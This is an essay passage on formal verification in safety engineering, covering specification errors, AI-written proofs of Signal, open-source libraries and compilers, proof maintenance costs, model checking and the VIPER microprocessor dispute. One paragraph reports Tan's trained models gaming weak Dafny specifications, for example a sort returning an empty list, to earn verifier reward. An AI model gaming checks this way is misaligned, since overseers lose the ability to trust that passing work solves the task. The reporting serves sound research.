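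The difference may come from which faults the researchers counted. The presentation covered faults in general, while Lutz singled out the dangerous ones and found that errors without safety consequences came more often from the design phase. Lutz's sample also contains only errors that survived until integration testing. Programmers had already removed many simple coding errors by then, which inflates the share attributed to requirements. The Executive's 34 incidents are a small, non-random sample. Still, specification errors make up a large share of two very different collections of safety problems, and a safety engineer has reason to care more about safety problems than about faults in general.

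One of the six recommendations in Lutz's paper is nonetheless to use formal specification alongside natural language, because Lutz linked vague or disorganised specifications to functional faults that affected safety more than twice as often as to those that did not. Undefined terms and missing cases are easier to notice in a formula than in prose. But formal specification helps most with requirements that someone has at least partly thought of. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, found that engineers on complex critical systems keep discovering requirements during deployment and afterwards. Each discovery changes the specification, and any proof built on it may need repair.

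### What AI changes

AI has made proofs much easier to produce, so the work left to people is increasingly the specification. The clearest example is AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that Google DeepMind announced on 10 November 2026. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used it to prove security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in Signal. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which protects past messages if a key leaks later. The proofs apply to the compiled machine code.

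The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean. The proof relies on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the security specifications and a formal description of what each processor instruction does. That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives a lower figure of over three million lines of proof, but even by that count the trusted part is below 1%.

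In Google DeepMind's four-week project to verify Signal's encryption code, people worked mainly on the specifications, a small part of the whole. One agent wrote specifications under human guidance. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) explains that researchers and several AI models turned Signal's security goals into formal statements, and that people reviewed every one. Agents then wrote the proofs on their own. Lean had to confirm each proof against the approved specification, so an agent could not succeed by proving something easier. The agents also flagged roughly 1% of the codebase for closer human review, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

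The researchers tested the specifications by putting two old Signal bugs, both fixed long ago, back into test copies of the program. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the buggy version violated a security theorem. If the specifications had been too weak to exclude those bugs, the faulty versions could have passed. The test can't rule out gaps that no known bug exposes. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes *Wired*'s report that the analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of the current code it covered.

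Signal was a favourable case for writing a specification because cryptographers have standard definitions of properties like forward secrecy, and the project built partly on earlier formal verification of Signal by people. By contrast, Sizewell's team had two informal documents and someone else's finished code. DeepMind's team also chose what the proof would cover. It excludes group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and leaks through timing or power use, and it assumes that the basic cryptographic operations are sound. A safety engineer would want to know who had examined each exclusion.

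AI can also reduce the amount of specification that people must read. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6 OS kernel* (2026) describes how AI agents verified a small operating system in 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Every function in the kernel needs its own specification, but people don't have to trust most of them, because Rocq rejects the proof of the top-level theorem if two of them conflict. Reviewers can therefore focus on that theorem and the hardware model. For the tank, the top-level theorem would be that the level stays below 100, which a process engineer can judge without knowing how the controller works.

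Letting AI write the trusted base is riskier. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the company Succinct reports that it tried this and later found mistakes in the trusted base, most of them only after its engineers had built a special auditing tool. The engineers would now write the trusted base by hand and leave only the proofs to the model. Claude seems to have behaved well. Where a mistake had weakened a theorem, it still proved the stronger version claimed in the original paper, although the weaker one would have been easier.

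Tan trained open-source models to write verified Dafny programs, rewarding them when the verifier accepted the result. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the gain came from programs that met a weak specification without solving the task, like the sorting program that returns an empty list. Tan then removed tasks with inadequate specifications and let the models revise their attempts, and the pass rate rose only from 9.7% to 31.1%. Gaps in a specification that did little harm before can become serious with such models, because human programmers usually guess the intention behind a sloppy specification and follow it, while training purely to satisfy the verifier doesn't reward a model for doing so.

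AI is more obviously useful for reviewing draft specifications. Abu Nassar and Farchi used English and some mathematics to describe a simulation of how knowledge spreads among inventors, and had an AI review the description before any coding. The AI pointed out that calculating one probability meant dividing by zero at the start, when nobody owned any knowledge. It also pointed out that the description didn't make clear whether new links between inventors lasted from one stage to the next. With the review, the work took about a sixth as long as it had when they corrected the program from its results.

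A person still has to decide what to specify. The AI recommended keeping the new links, but the author wanted them removed after every stage. The AI had also asked whether a small group inside a larger connected group should count separately, which affects who gains knowledge. The author's clarifications never settled this, yet the AI's second review called the description unambiguous. This was one toy simulation, and nobody inspected the generated code, so the time saving may not carry over to a braking system. Abu Nassar and Farchi also saw the AI leave out parts of specifications longer than a few pages, and safety requirements often run to hundreds of pages.

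It is hard to measure how well AI writes specifications, because scoring one requires a correct answer to compare it with. The CLEVER benchmark, described in the newsletter *May June 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI* (2025), supplies a hidden reference specification for each task. Models from early 2025 did poorly on it. Today's would surely do better, but an engineer specifying a new system has no such reference. The investment firm Paradigm also lacked one for Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains, whose only complete definition is its compiler. In *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, Paradigm presents a formal description of the language in Lean, says it expects the description to contain many undetected errors, and awards points to anyone who finds one. This works because people can run the real compiler and compare its behavior with the description,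 whereas the public can't check a reactor's specification by experimenting on the reactor.

It now takes less work to draft a specification, look for contradictions in it and test it against old bugs. But somebody must still know what the plant should do and take responsibility for the answer. Donaldson warns that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification, so reviewing and testing specifications matters more than ever.

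### Systems that may resist specification

Some researchers doubt that anyone could write an adequate specification for certain physical systems or for the behaviour of AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes verifying AI systems against a mathematical model of the world and a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. In its favour, engineers already reason from approximate models with safety margins, as with the tank, and a specification can rule out a particular harm without describing everything people value. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that the worst threats from AI involve things like human bodies and societies, which nobody can model or measure well enough for a proof to give strong guarantees. Similar doubts apply to ordinary control software. Lutz cites Leveson's 1991 list of assumptions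 that often turn out false, including that engineers can realistically predict a program's environment and correctly specify its behaviour in all circumstances. The sceptics have the better case when the goal is broad, such as "cause no harm", but not when it is narrow and has measurable limits. Donaldson's current project has a narrow goal, which is to verify the software that runs large language models. This software has an unusually clear specification, because a model computes each next token (a word or piece of a word) as a well-defined function of its weights and the preceding text. A proof would show that the software computes that function correctly, but not that the model's output is safe.

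## The cost of producing a proof and keeping it valid

Once a project has an adequate specification, somebody has to prove that the system meets it, and prove it again whenever the system changes. For most of the history of formal verification, this was prohibitively expensive. Kleppmann wrote in December 2025 that, for most systems, the bugs were expected to cost less than the proofs that would eliminate them. The sources of this expense differ between proof assistants, model checkers and annotation-based verifiers, and AI has reduced some of them much more than others.

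### seL4 and CompCert

Traditionally, a person using a proof assistant had to supply every step that the machine could not fill in, and a real program needs many such steps. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart). Its developers proved that the C code does what its specification says. According to Kleppmann, as of 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. That is about 23 lines of proof and, assuming 220 working days a year, half a day of work for each line of C.

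According to Donaldson, about 165,000 of the lines are refinement proofs, which show that a detailed description of the kernel, ultimately the C code, does only what a more abstract description allows. The total of 200,000 also includes frameworks, libraries and tool-generated proofs. For the refinement proofs alone, the ratio is 19 to 1.

CompCert, a C compiler, has a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program prescribes. The development has 42,000 lines of Rocq. About 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define the meaning of the languages it translates between, and 32,000 are the proof, or a little over five lines of proof per line of compiler.

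Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, warns against comparing proof-to-code ratios across projects, and these two projects differ in too many ways to show that kernels take four times as much work to verify as compilers. CompCert's developers wrote the compiler in Rocq's own language, so the program was already in the notation of the proof. The seL4 proof had to cover C code, with its pointers and direct memory access. The 200,000 lines for seL4 include libraries, whereas the 32,000 for CompCert exclude the language definitions. The projects also proved different theorems, and a line of Isabelle may prove more or less than a line of Rocq.

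Even within one project, the ratio is a poor guide to how much work it would take to verify a larger system. Donaldson cites an empirical study of the seL4 proofs and the largest software verifications in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of Isabelle proofs. The study suggests that proof size grows with the square of the size of the statement being proved. A statement ten times as long would then need about a hundred times as much proof.

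If this holds, splitting a statement into two of half the size would halve the total amount of proof, because each would need only a quarter as much. But this reduction depends on finding two parts that are largely independent. Members of the seL4 team reported that interfaces between parts of a proof are "rarely small or stable", although they structured the major proof steps so that several people could work on them at once.

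This kind of work is also difficult to plan. Donaldson writes that the user of a proof assistant never knows how close the end is. A minor lemma may turn out to need extra machinery, which the user then has to add to every theorem that depends on the lemma. A subtle flaw in a definition may make the main theorem false as stated, so that much of the proof needs rebuilding. A project manager might accept a proof that takes two years, but would find it harder to accept one that could take one year or four.

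### What a small change does to a proof

The tank from the first section shows why repairing a proof can take more work than the change that broke it. Suppose the site replaces the inlet valve with one that responds a cycle late. The tank is still safe because the level stays below 99, but the old proof fails because the level can now pass 97. Changing 97 to 99 in the proof does not repair it. The induction step would have to show that a level below 99 in one cycle stays below 99 in the next, but a level of 98 with the valve open would lead to 100. That combination never occurs, but the statement "the level is below 99" does not exclude it.

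The invariant needs a second part:

- the level is below 99;
- if the valve is open in this cycle, the level is below 97.

The induction works with both parts. If the valve is open, the level is below 97 and rises by at most 2, so it stays below 99. If the valve is shut, the level doesn't rise. The valve will be open in the next cycle only if the level is below 95 now. In that case the next level is below 97, so the second part holds again.

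A change to one component has forced the engineer to find a new invariant. Any other theorem that relied on the level staying below 97, such as one showing that a high-level alarm never sounds in normal operation, now needs a different proof or must be abandoned.

The seL4 team had the same experience on a larger scale. Donaldson reports that when they added reply capabilities, which give a program the right to answer another program's message, re-verification took around a person-year. That is a twentieth of the effort the whole proof had taken by 2009. At that rate, a team that added such a feature every three months would need four proof engineers just to keep the proof valid. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis predicted this difficulty in 1979, arguing that real programs keep changing and that a modified program may be no easier to verify than the original.

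Safety engineers cannot avoid changes by freezing the design. Some of the control-system incidents that the Health and Safety Executive reviewed began with a change made after commissioning. A proof of the original design does not protect against such incidents unless somebody updates it. Donaldson points out that having to update proofs fits badly with agile development, where teams deliver small changes quickly.

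### Too many states to search

Model checking needs no human argument, but the search through a system's states becomes too long to finish as the system grows. A single tank has only about 100 states. If several tanks share a pipeline, the engineer can't check each one alone, and every combination of levels is a separate state. The last column of the table assumes that the tool examines a million states a second.

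| Tanks | States | Time to search them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | a fraction of a second |
| 3 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 5 | 10 billion | nearly 3 hours |
| 10 | 100 billion billion | about 3 million years |

Donaldson describes the main ways of reducing the search. One is abstraction, which throws away detail. The controller's behaviour depends only on whether the level has reached 95, so the engineer can sort levels into three groups: 94 or lower, 95 or 96, and 97 or higher. A level in the lowest group can rise to 96 at most, and one in the middle group can't rise because the valve is shut, so no tank ever enters the highest group. This grouping leaves 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations for ten tanks, which a computer can search immediately.

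The wrong groups can cause false alarms, though. With only two groups, 96 or lower and 97 or higher, the tool can't rule out that the valve is open at 96, so it reports a run past 97 that can't happen. Some tools use such a false alarm to choose a finer grouping automatically, which here would mean splitting the lower group at 95. This often works, but on some systems the tool keeps splitting groups forever without reaching a proof.

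Symmetry can also help. If all ten tanks are identical and connected in the same way, it doesn't matter which tank has which level. That shrinks the search by a factor of up to 3.6 million, the number of ways to order ten tanks, but the search would still take more than a year. If the tanks are connected in a ring, symmetry shrinks the search only by a factor of ten, and if every tank is different, it doesn't help at all.

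Other methods represent huge sets of states as compact formulas, and have let engineers verify systems orders of magnitude larger than before. But the size of the formulas can depend heavily on details such as the order in which the tool processes the variables. For programs with unbounded numbers or memory, most interesting questions are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. Faster computers won't change that, and they help only a little with exponential growth, since a computer a hundred times faster could handle just one more tank.

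### Amazon's authorization engine

Annotation-based verifiers leave most of the proof to an automatic solver, and their typical problem is that the solver can fail on a proof it completed the day before.

This happens because many conditions apply to every member of a large or infinite collection. A requirement for the tank may be that, for every cycle in which the reading is at least 93, the valve is fully shut two cycles later. The solver can't try every cycle, so it selects which ones to substitute by searching for expressions that match certain patterns. The selection depends on exactly how the formula is written. Donaldson notes that renaming a variable or reordering some assertions can make a successful proof fail or time out, even though neither change affects the meaning.

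*Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* (2025), a paper by Amazon's engineers, describes how they spent four years building a new authorization engine for Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud computing business. The engine decides whether each request to the cloud is allowed under the customer's access rules, about a billion times a second. The engineers wrote it in Dafny, proved that the code follows a formal specification of the access rules, and then translated it into Java. To check that the specification matched what customers relied on, they also compared the new engine with the old one on 10¹⁵ samples from real use. They deployed it in 2024 without incident, and it ran three times as fast as the old one. The proof helped them make it faster because they could optimise the code without worrying that they had changed some customer's permissions.

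But as the code grew, the proofs became so brittle that they delayed deployments. Other production teams at Amazon saw verified code stop verifying after small, seemingly unrelated edits. Amazon has said this instability hindered the adoption of Dafny, and has published guidance on structuring code to reduce it.

The seL4 team at least got a new feature from its person-year of work. An engineer who spends a day getting a solver to find the same proof again gains nothing new, and can't predict when the problem will recur. This would be particularly awkward in a safety system if an urgent correction had to wait because the proof of some other part had timed out.

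### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published proofs on a scale that would have been impractical to attempt by hand. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them were already in OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, which means running it on very many automatically generated inputs.

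The choice of libraries avoided most of the work of writing specifications. To fuzz a library, a developer writes a small program, called the entry point, that passes arbitrary data to the library, such as bytes for an image library to decode. The fuzzer runs this program repeatedly with different data and watches for crashes. Everyone involved already agrees that the library should cope with whatever it receives. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic expressed this expectation as the property that, for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude then wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them.

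Claude proved this for 239 entry points. A fuzzer could never establish it, because it would have to test every input under 64 MB, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) both report that the proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET adds that a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. The two line counts are reasonably consistent, because 239 programs at 600,000 lines each would need 143 million. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) says Claude wrote a billion lines for the same project, which is hard to reconcile with the average per program.

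At seL4's pace of 10,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines of proof would take 18,000 person-years. Anthropic and Theorem produced them in a few weeks. The comparison exaggerates the gain because people would have looked for much shorter proofs, and because the absence of crashes is a weaker property than seL4's full agreement with a specification. But it shows that the length of a proof no longer indicates how much human work went into it.

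The attempt to prove the programs safe also exposed errors in them. According to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors missed by fuzzing, a common and well-funded kind of testing that was already in use on these libraries. They included mistakes in logic and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

The project also included two proofs of stronger properties. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the usual interpreter, behaves. The team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and CPython itself. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases. The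 team could not have found these through the proof, because it compared the new interpreter only with the description of CPython.

### What the no-crash proofs leave out

The theorems apply to one compiled version of each program, running on RISC-V, a processor design with a relatively simple instruction set. They also assume a simplified model of the machine. EconoTimes lists the conditions as a single thread of execution, all library code built into one file, a fixed amount of memory, and a formal model of how Linux responds. OpenNET notes that the proofs do not cover faults from multithreading, from libraries loaded while the program runs, or from misbehaving hardware. The 239 exclude the targets that Claude could not prove, for which Anthropic is publishing the specifications. Where Claude had to correct the code first, the theorem is about the corrected version.

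The restriction to RISC-V is already weakening. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code worked on machine code for ARM processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor family in most desktop computers and servers. Modeling x86 is notably harder than modeling RISC-V. The project used AI models guided by human experts, and Leip believes the proof is the first of its kind to be published.

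The restriction to crashes is more serious for safety engineering. A controller can let a petrol tank overflow by keeping the valve open, all without crashing. The property also suits a library, which processes some data and finishes, better than a tank controller, which runs for years and must act correctly and on time in every cycle. A no-crash proof would still be useful, because a crashed controller can't close a valve, but it covers only one branch of the fault tree.

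Because the proof was about compiled code, nobody had to rewrite the libraries in a language designed for verification, as Amazon did, and the proof doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. But it applies only to that exact sequence of instructions. A new version of the compiler can change the instructions even when the source code stays the same, and the proof then has to be repaired or regenerated. A proof about source code remains valid when the compiler changes, but the engineer has to trust the compiler or use a verified one like CompCert.

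### Kleppmann's forecast after a year

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. A specialist still had to guide the AI then, but Kleppmann expected the process to become fully automatic "in the next few years", which would make verification vastly cheaper. He also expected demand to grow, because people would rather have a proof that AI-written code is correct than review the code themselves.

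Kleppmann's forecast about the cost came true early. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier stage, when Claude could complete many complex proof steps by itself but needed an expert to manage the project. By the summer of 2026, Claude needed much less supervision. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes asking Claude to use Isabelle to prove the main result of a new paper in financial mathematics. Traytel knows Isabelle well but claims to be clueless about the mathematics, and chose the topic partly to avoid the temptation to check on Claude every hour. The prompts were mostly the original request and encouragement to keep going. After three weeks, Claude had finished a proof of more than 100,000 lines, half the length of seL4's.

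That example came from mathematics, where the statement to prove was already in the paper. Hickey (2026), *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, describes a project closer to engineering. Hickey spent evenings and weekends for five weeks directing a group of AI agents, which produced a verified compiler, a small verified system for running several tasks, and a processor design that was sent for manufacturing. No person reviewed any of the proofs. The agents and the proof checker caught more than 250 errors, including designs that didn't work and claims that went beyond the evidence, and no incorrect proof entered the record.

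Hickey's compiler and its proofs take up about 5,000 lines of Lean, much less than CompCert, but they handle a small purpose-built language rather than C. In the processor design as first submitted, only 288 of the 902 storage elements came from descriptions that Lean had checked, and the agents wrote the hardware code for the rest without such a proof. Hickey has worked on formal reasoning since the 1990s and doesn't claim that other people would get the same results. The project shows that one specialist can now do what used to take an expert team, which greatly reduces the cost, but it doesn't yet show that an ordinary engineer could do it.

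Whether verification has become mainstream depends on whose work one looks at. Keles says it has, citing the growing number of verification start-ups and interest from the people who lead the main AI coding tools. In one example from *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), the head of Anthropic's coding tool had a model formalise one of the company's software kits, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcome this as a way to find bugs but say it does not yet establish that the code is correct.

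All of this evidence comes from software companies and security researchers, whose code runs on ordinary computers and who can adopt a new method as soon as it works. None of these projects verified a brake controller or a reactor protection system for use, so they don't show that safety engineers have changed their practice. Kleppmann suspected that the limiting factor would soon be culture, because people needed to realise that formal methods had become practical. Tolmach and Klaus see a more technical limit in writing the specification and choosing the right model and assumptions. They sell that kind of expertise, but the Signal project supports their view.

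### What AI has not made cheap

AI has helped most with finding and repairing proofs, the two tasks that used to take person-years of work. Language models suit these tasks because a proof is hard to find but easy to check, so a failed attempt wastes only time and computing.

There is stronger evidence that AI can find proofs than that it can maintain them. The large results of 2026 are mostly first proofs, which don't show whether a proof can be kept valid through years of changes to a real system. Donaldson expects that automatic repair could make verification compatible with rapid development. Regenerating a broken proof from scratch may also become an option when it takes weeks of computing instead of years of work. But if no person has read a 600,000-line proof, engineers depend on AI to repair it, and nobody on the team knows the argument well enough to step in if the model gets stuck.

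AI can also handle some of the work that unstable solvers create. Donaldson suggests that an agent could watch for proofs that break after an update, then adjust the solver's settings and the program's annotations until the proofs pass again. The solvers would still be unstable, but engineers would spend less time fixing broken proofs.

Donaldson doubts that AI fundamentally changes the problem of exponential state growth, because no language model can make a system's state space smaller. Searching for proofs is also intractable in general, and AI has become very good at it, but Donaldson argues that writing a proof is more like programming than like solving the worst cases of a hard search problem.

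A model checker has to consider combinations of levels in ten tanks, whereas an invariant such as "every tank is below 97" can be proved with the same short argument for ten tanks or a thousand. People used model checkers partly because invariants were so hard to find. If AI can find them easily, proof may become a realistic alternative for some systems that are too large to search. Model checkers are still better at producing a concrete run that shows how the system fails, which engineers value.

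Computing is now a separate cost. Donaldson warns that verification on this scale uses a great deal of it, which has an environmental impact, and that only people with access to the best models can benefit. Traytel kept reaching the limits of an ordinary paid subscription, so when the strongest model's allowance ran out, a weaker one continued from its notes. Hickey also managed with consumer subscriptions. These were single projects by experts, though, and the few weeks Anthropic took don't show the price of the computing, because Anthropic runs its own models. A manufacturer that had to repeat such a proof for every release would pay for the computing each time.

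Access may be the harder problem for safety-critical work. Some manufacturers of military or nuclear equipment can't send their designs to an outside company's servers, so they would have to rely on models they can run themselves. If those models were weaker, the proof checker would still reject false proofs, but more attempts would fail and people would have to finish more proofs by hand.

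## Disputes over what a proof of correctness shows

A proof of correctness, even a cheap one, is useless unless it gives people good reason to trust the system. Some critics have doubted that proofs of programs can do this, because nobody reads them. Others have objected that a proof covers only a mathematical model of the system, so it may not rule out accidents in the physical machine.

### Proofs that nobody reads

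*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) begins with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. After writing a proof, the author explains it to colleagues, referees examine it, and other mathematicians restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in their work. This process exposes errors, sometimes slowly. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. In another case, American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then produced a new proof that supported the Americans, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider its result.

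De Millo and colleagues argued that proofs of programs would never get this treatment, because they are long, shallow and dull. Nobody sketches such proofs on a napkin for a friend, so people can only accept them blindly or reject them. They imagined a programmer who gives an automatic verifier 300 lines of code and returns hours later to find 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would still not know whether the program was reliable or safe. They also doubted that a verifier would ever give that message for a real program.

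De Millo and colleagues' second argument was that programs keep changing. Specifications of sorting algorithms can last for decades, but those of real systems change daily or even hourly, and altering one line can wreck a program unpredictably. They saw no reason to expect a proof to carry over to a program that differed by a single line, or proofs of the parts to add up to a proof of the whole. They also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe that a system can't fail remove its protections against failure. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors, because verified programs should not have any.

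The journal printed letters about the paper in November 1979, under the heading *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Several came from grateful practitioners. Richard Hill, who worked on statistical software, would rather have a program with two bugs now than a perfect one next year. Leslie Lamport replied that a program without any demonstration of its correctness is like a conjecture, and that a general election can't decide whether a theorem is true. W. D. Maurer pointed out that nobody reads compiled machine code either, but people trust the compiler, and hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way. Maurer also argued that unchanged subroutines keep their proofs, so a careful change to a program should require a somewhat larger change to the proof, but not a new one. De Millo and colleagues answered that there was "absolutely no objective evidence" that verification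 worked as well as even ad hoc testing.

Maurer was right that a proof can be trusted without many people reading it. Mathematicians have to scrutinise each other's proofs partly because those proofs skip steps, whereas a proof assistant checks every step. People then have to trust the proof assistant, but they use the same one for many unrelated proofs, which gives them many chances to find its faults. De Millo and colleagues had recommended building general-purpose software that becomes more reliable as more people use it. They were also wrong that no real program would ever be verified, as seL4 and CompCert show.

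Both sides were partly right about the work needed to re-verify software after a change. Re-verifying seL4 after adding one feature took far less work than verifying it from scratch, but it still took around a person-year.

The argument holds up best on specifications. De Millo and colleagues observed that what people want from a program is informal, so the step from those wants to a formal specification must be informal too. A proof assistant can't check that step, and discussion among people who know the plant is still the main way to find mistakes in it. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, recalls that a colleague of the editor of a collection of classic papers thought the 1979 paper went too far. That is a fair criticism of the paper's prediction that verification was bound to fail, but not of its point about specifications.

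### Proofs about models and machines

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program verification*. He accepted that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures. But he argued that a program that makes a physical machine do something is a different kind of thing, and that logic alone can't guarantee how the machine will behave, however much proof techniques improve.

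The tank controller's rule, "close the valve at 95 or above", implies that the controller sends the close command at 96. The claim that the physical controller will actually send it is a prediction about silicon, wiring and a power supply. A failed transistor could make that prediction false even though the proof is correct. Evidence for the prediction has to come from observing such controllers, and no number of observations makes it certain.

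The replies to Fetzer were angry. A letter titled *Editorial Process Verification* accused him of misrepresenting the field by assuming that it aims at an absolute guarantee. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes in a few lines the claim that nobody can verify a program. If the specification is a statement that is always true, any real program satisfies it, and the proof takes one step. But an engineer can't learn from such a proof whether the valve will close.

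The letter's complaint matters more in practice. Engineers calculate the stresses in a bridge from an idealised model, and the result is useful even though it guarantees nothing about the actual steel. Fetzer's point is correct, and it applies equally to machine-checked proofs, because a better proof checker doesn't make the model more accurate. But it also applies to every engineering calculation, and testing can't provide a guarantee either. His point is a good reason to be careful about what one claims for a proof, as the makers of a British microprocessor soon learned publicly.

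### The VIPER microprocessor

A team of three led by John Cullyer developed VIPER, the "verifiable integrated processor for enhanced reliability", in the 1980s at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern. *The VIPER Microprocessor* (Kershaw, 1987) explains that the team developed it because computers could prevent many accidents caused by human error but weren't reliable enough to put in charge of lives. Existing microprocessors were too complex for formal methods, and many ignored errors such as arithmetic overflow. VIPER was deliberately simple, with no interrupts and no ability to multiply or divide. If a signed addition overflowed, or the memory took more than 63 clock cycles to respond, it stopped and signalled an error.

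The team planned to connect four descriptions of the chip, from the most abstract to the most detailed:

- the instruction set, which gives the effect of each instruction on the memory and on the registers a programmer can see;
- the major states, which are the steps that carry out an instruction, such as fetching it or reading the memory;
- the blocks, which are components such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit, with the connections between them;
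- the gates, which make up the circuit that the manufacturers built.

If each description correctly implemented the one above it, the gates would correctly implement the instruction set. The status of each link between descriptions by the end of the 1980s was as follows.

| Link | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set to major states | A proof by hand, then a machine-checked proof | Proved, after corrections |
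| Major states to blocks | Replaced by a direct link from the instruction set to the blocks | Abandoned |
| Instruction set to blocks | Derived the effect of every type of instruction on the blocks | Final comparison unfinished |
| Blocks to gates | Simulation with more than 6,000 input patterns | Never shown to cover every case |

Cullyer's hand proof of the first link took three weeks. MacKenzie (1996) reports in *Knowing Machines* that Avra Cohn of Cambridge University then spent six months on a machine-checked version with more than a million steps, using the proof assistant HOL. It exposed errors that Cullyer had missed. For example, the major-state description checked whether the previous instruction was legal, rather than the one just fetched. The chips didn't have this fault, because nobody had built them from that description. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn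 adds that the proof did not ensure very much. Both descriptions represented the arithmetic unit by the same expression, so the proof did not cover what the unit did.

The block description consisted partly of drawings, which Cohn had to translate into logic. In the first attempt two line names were swapped, but the results still looked plausible, and Cohn found the mistake only later, without any systematic search. After seven million steps, Cohn had derived what the blocks do for each type of instruction, but had not proved that this matched the instruction set. For addition, one description kept the last 32 bits of a 34-bit sum and the other the last 32 bits of a 33-bit sum. A person can see that the answers should agree, but HOL had no library of theorems about strings of bits to prove it with. Cohn stopped in 1988, partly because finishing would have taken a lot of work for little research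 interest.

RSRE checked the link to the gates with a kind of simulation it called "intelligent exhaustion". If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so a single test with the other input marked "unknown" covers two cases. The method saves much less work for arithmetic. Checking the carry from a 32-bit adder would take on the order of 2³⁴ (17 billion) patterns. RSRE therefore simulated the arithmetic unit as eight 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the logic that joined them.

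Even a complete chain of proofs could not have shown that the chip's reset and memory time-out worked, because the top-level description left out both of these safety features.

The publicity for VIPER mentioned none of this. Kershaw wrote in November 1987 that formal techniques had shown that the design implied the top-level specification. Charter Technologies, a small firm licensed to sell VIPER's development tools, advertised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification. *New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip", and *Electronics Weekly* called it "failsafe". In April 1988, a defence minister expected critical military equipment to use VIPER from the early 1990s, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1988).

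Cohn objected publicly, arguing that a proof can cover only descriptions of a chip and of its designers' intentions, not the physical chip or the intentions themselves. An advertisement saying that the gate-level design had been proved could be "called a false claim", and treating such statements as assurances against design failure "could have catastrophic results". Cohn thought that anyone who calls a system verified should also state how detailed the models were, what the proof assumed and which behaviour it left out.

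NASA commissioned an outside review from Computational Logic, a Texas firm that was developing its own verified processor. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, accepted only the first link as a finished formal proof and concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified". The firm was a potential rival, but Cullyer had repeatedly written "agreed" in the margins of a draft. In a foreword, Kershaw accepted Fetzer's point about physical devices and reported that a new tool had since confirmed the gate-level design of a later version, apart from some comparators.

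By then other companies depended on the claim. A July 1990 *Computer Weekly* article, reposted in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990), reported that Teknis, an Australian firm building a railway-crossing control system around VIPER, was threatening to sue for misrepresentation. Charter said it hadn't seen Cohn's findings until mid-1989, a year after RSRE received them. In January 1991 Charter took the ministry to the High Court, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested the case, but Charter went into liquidation before a hearing, so no judge ruled on what counts as a mathematical proof.

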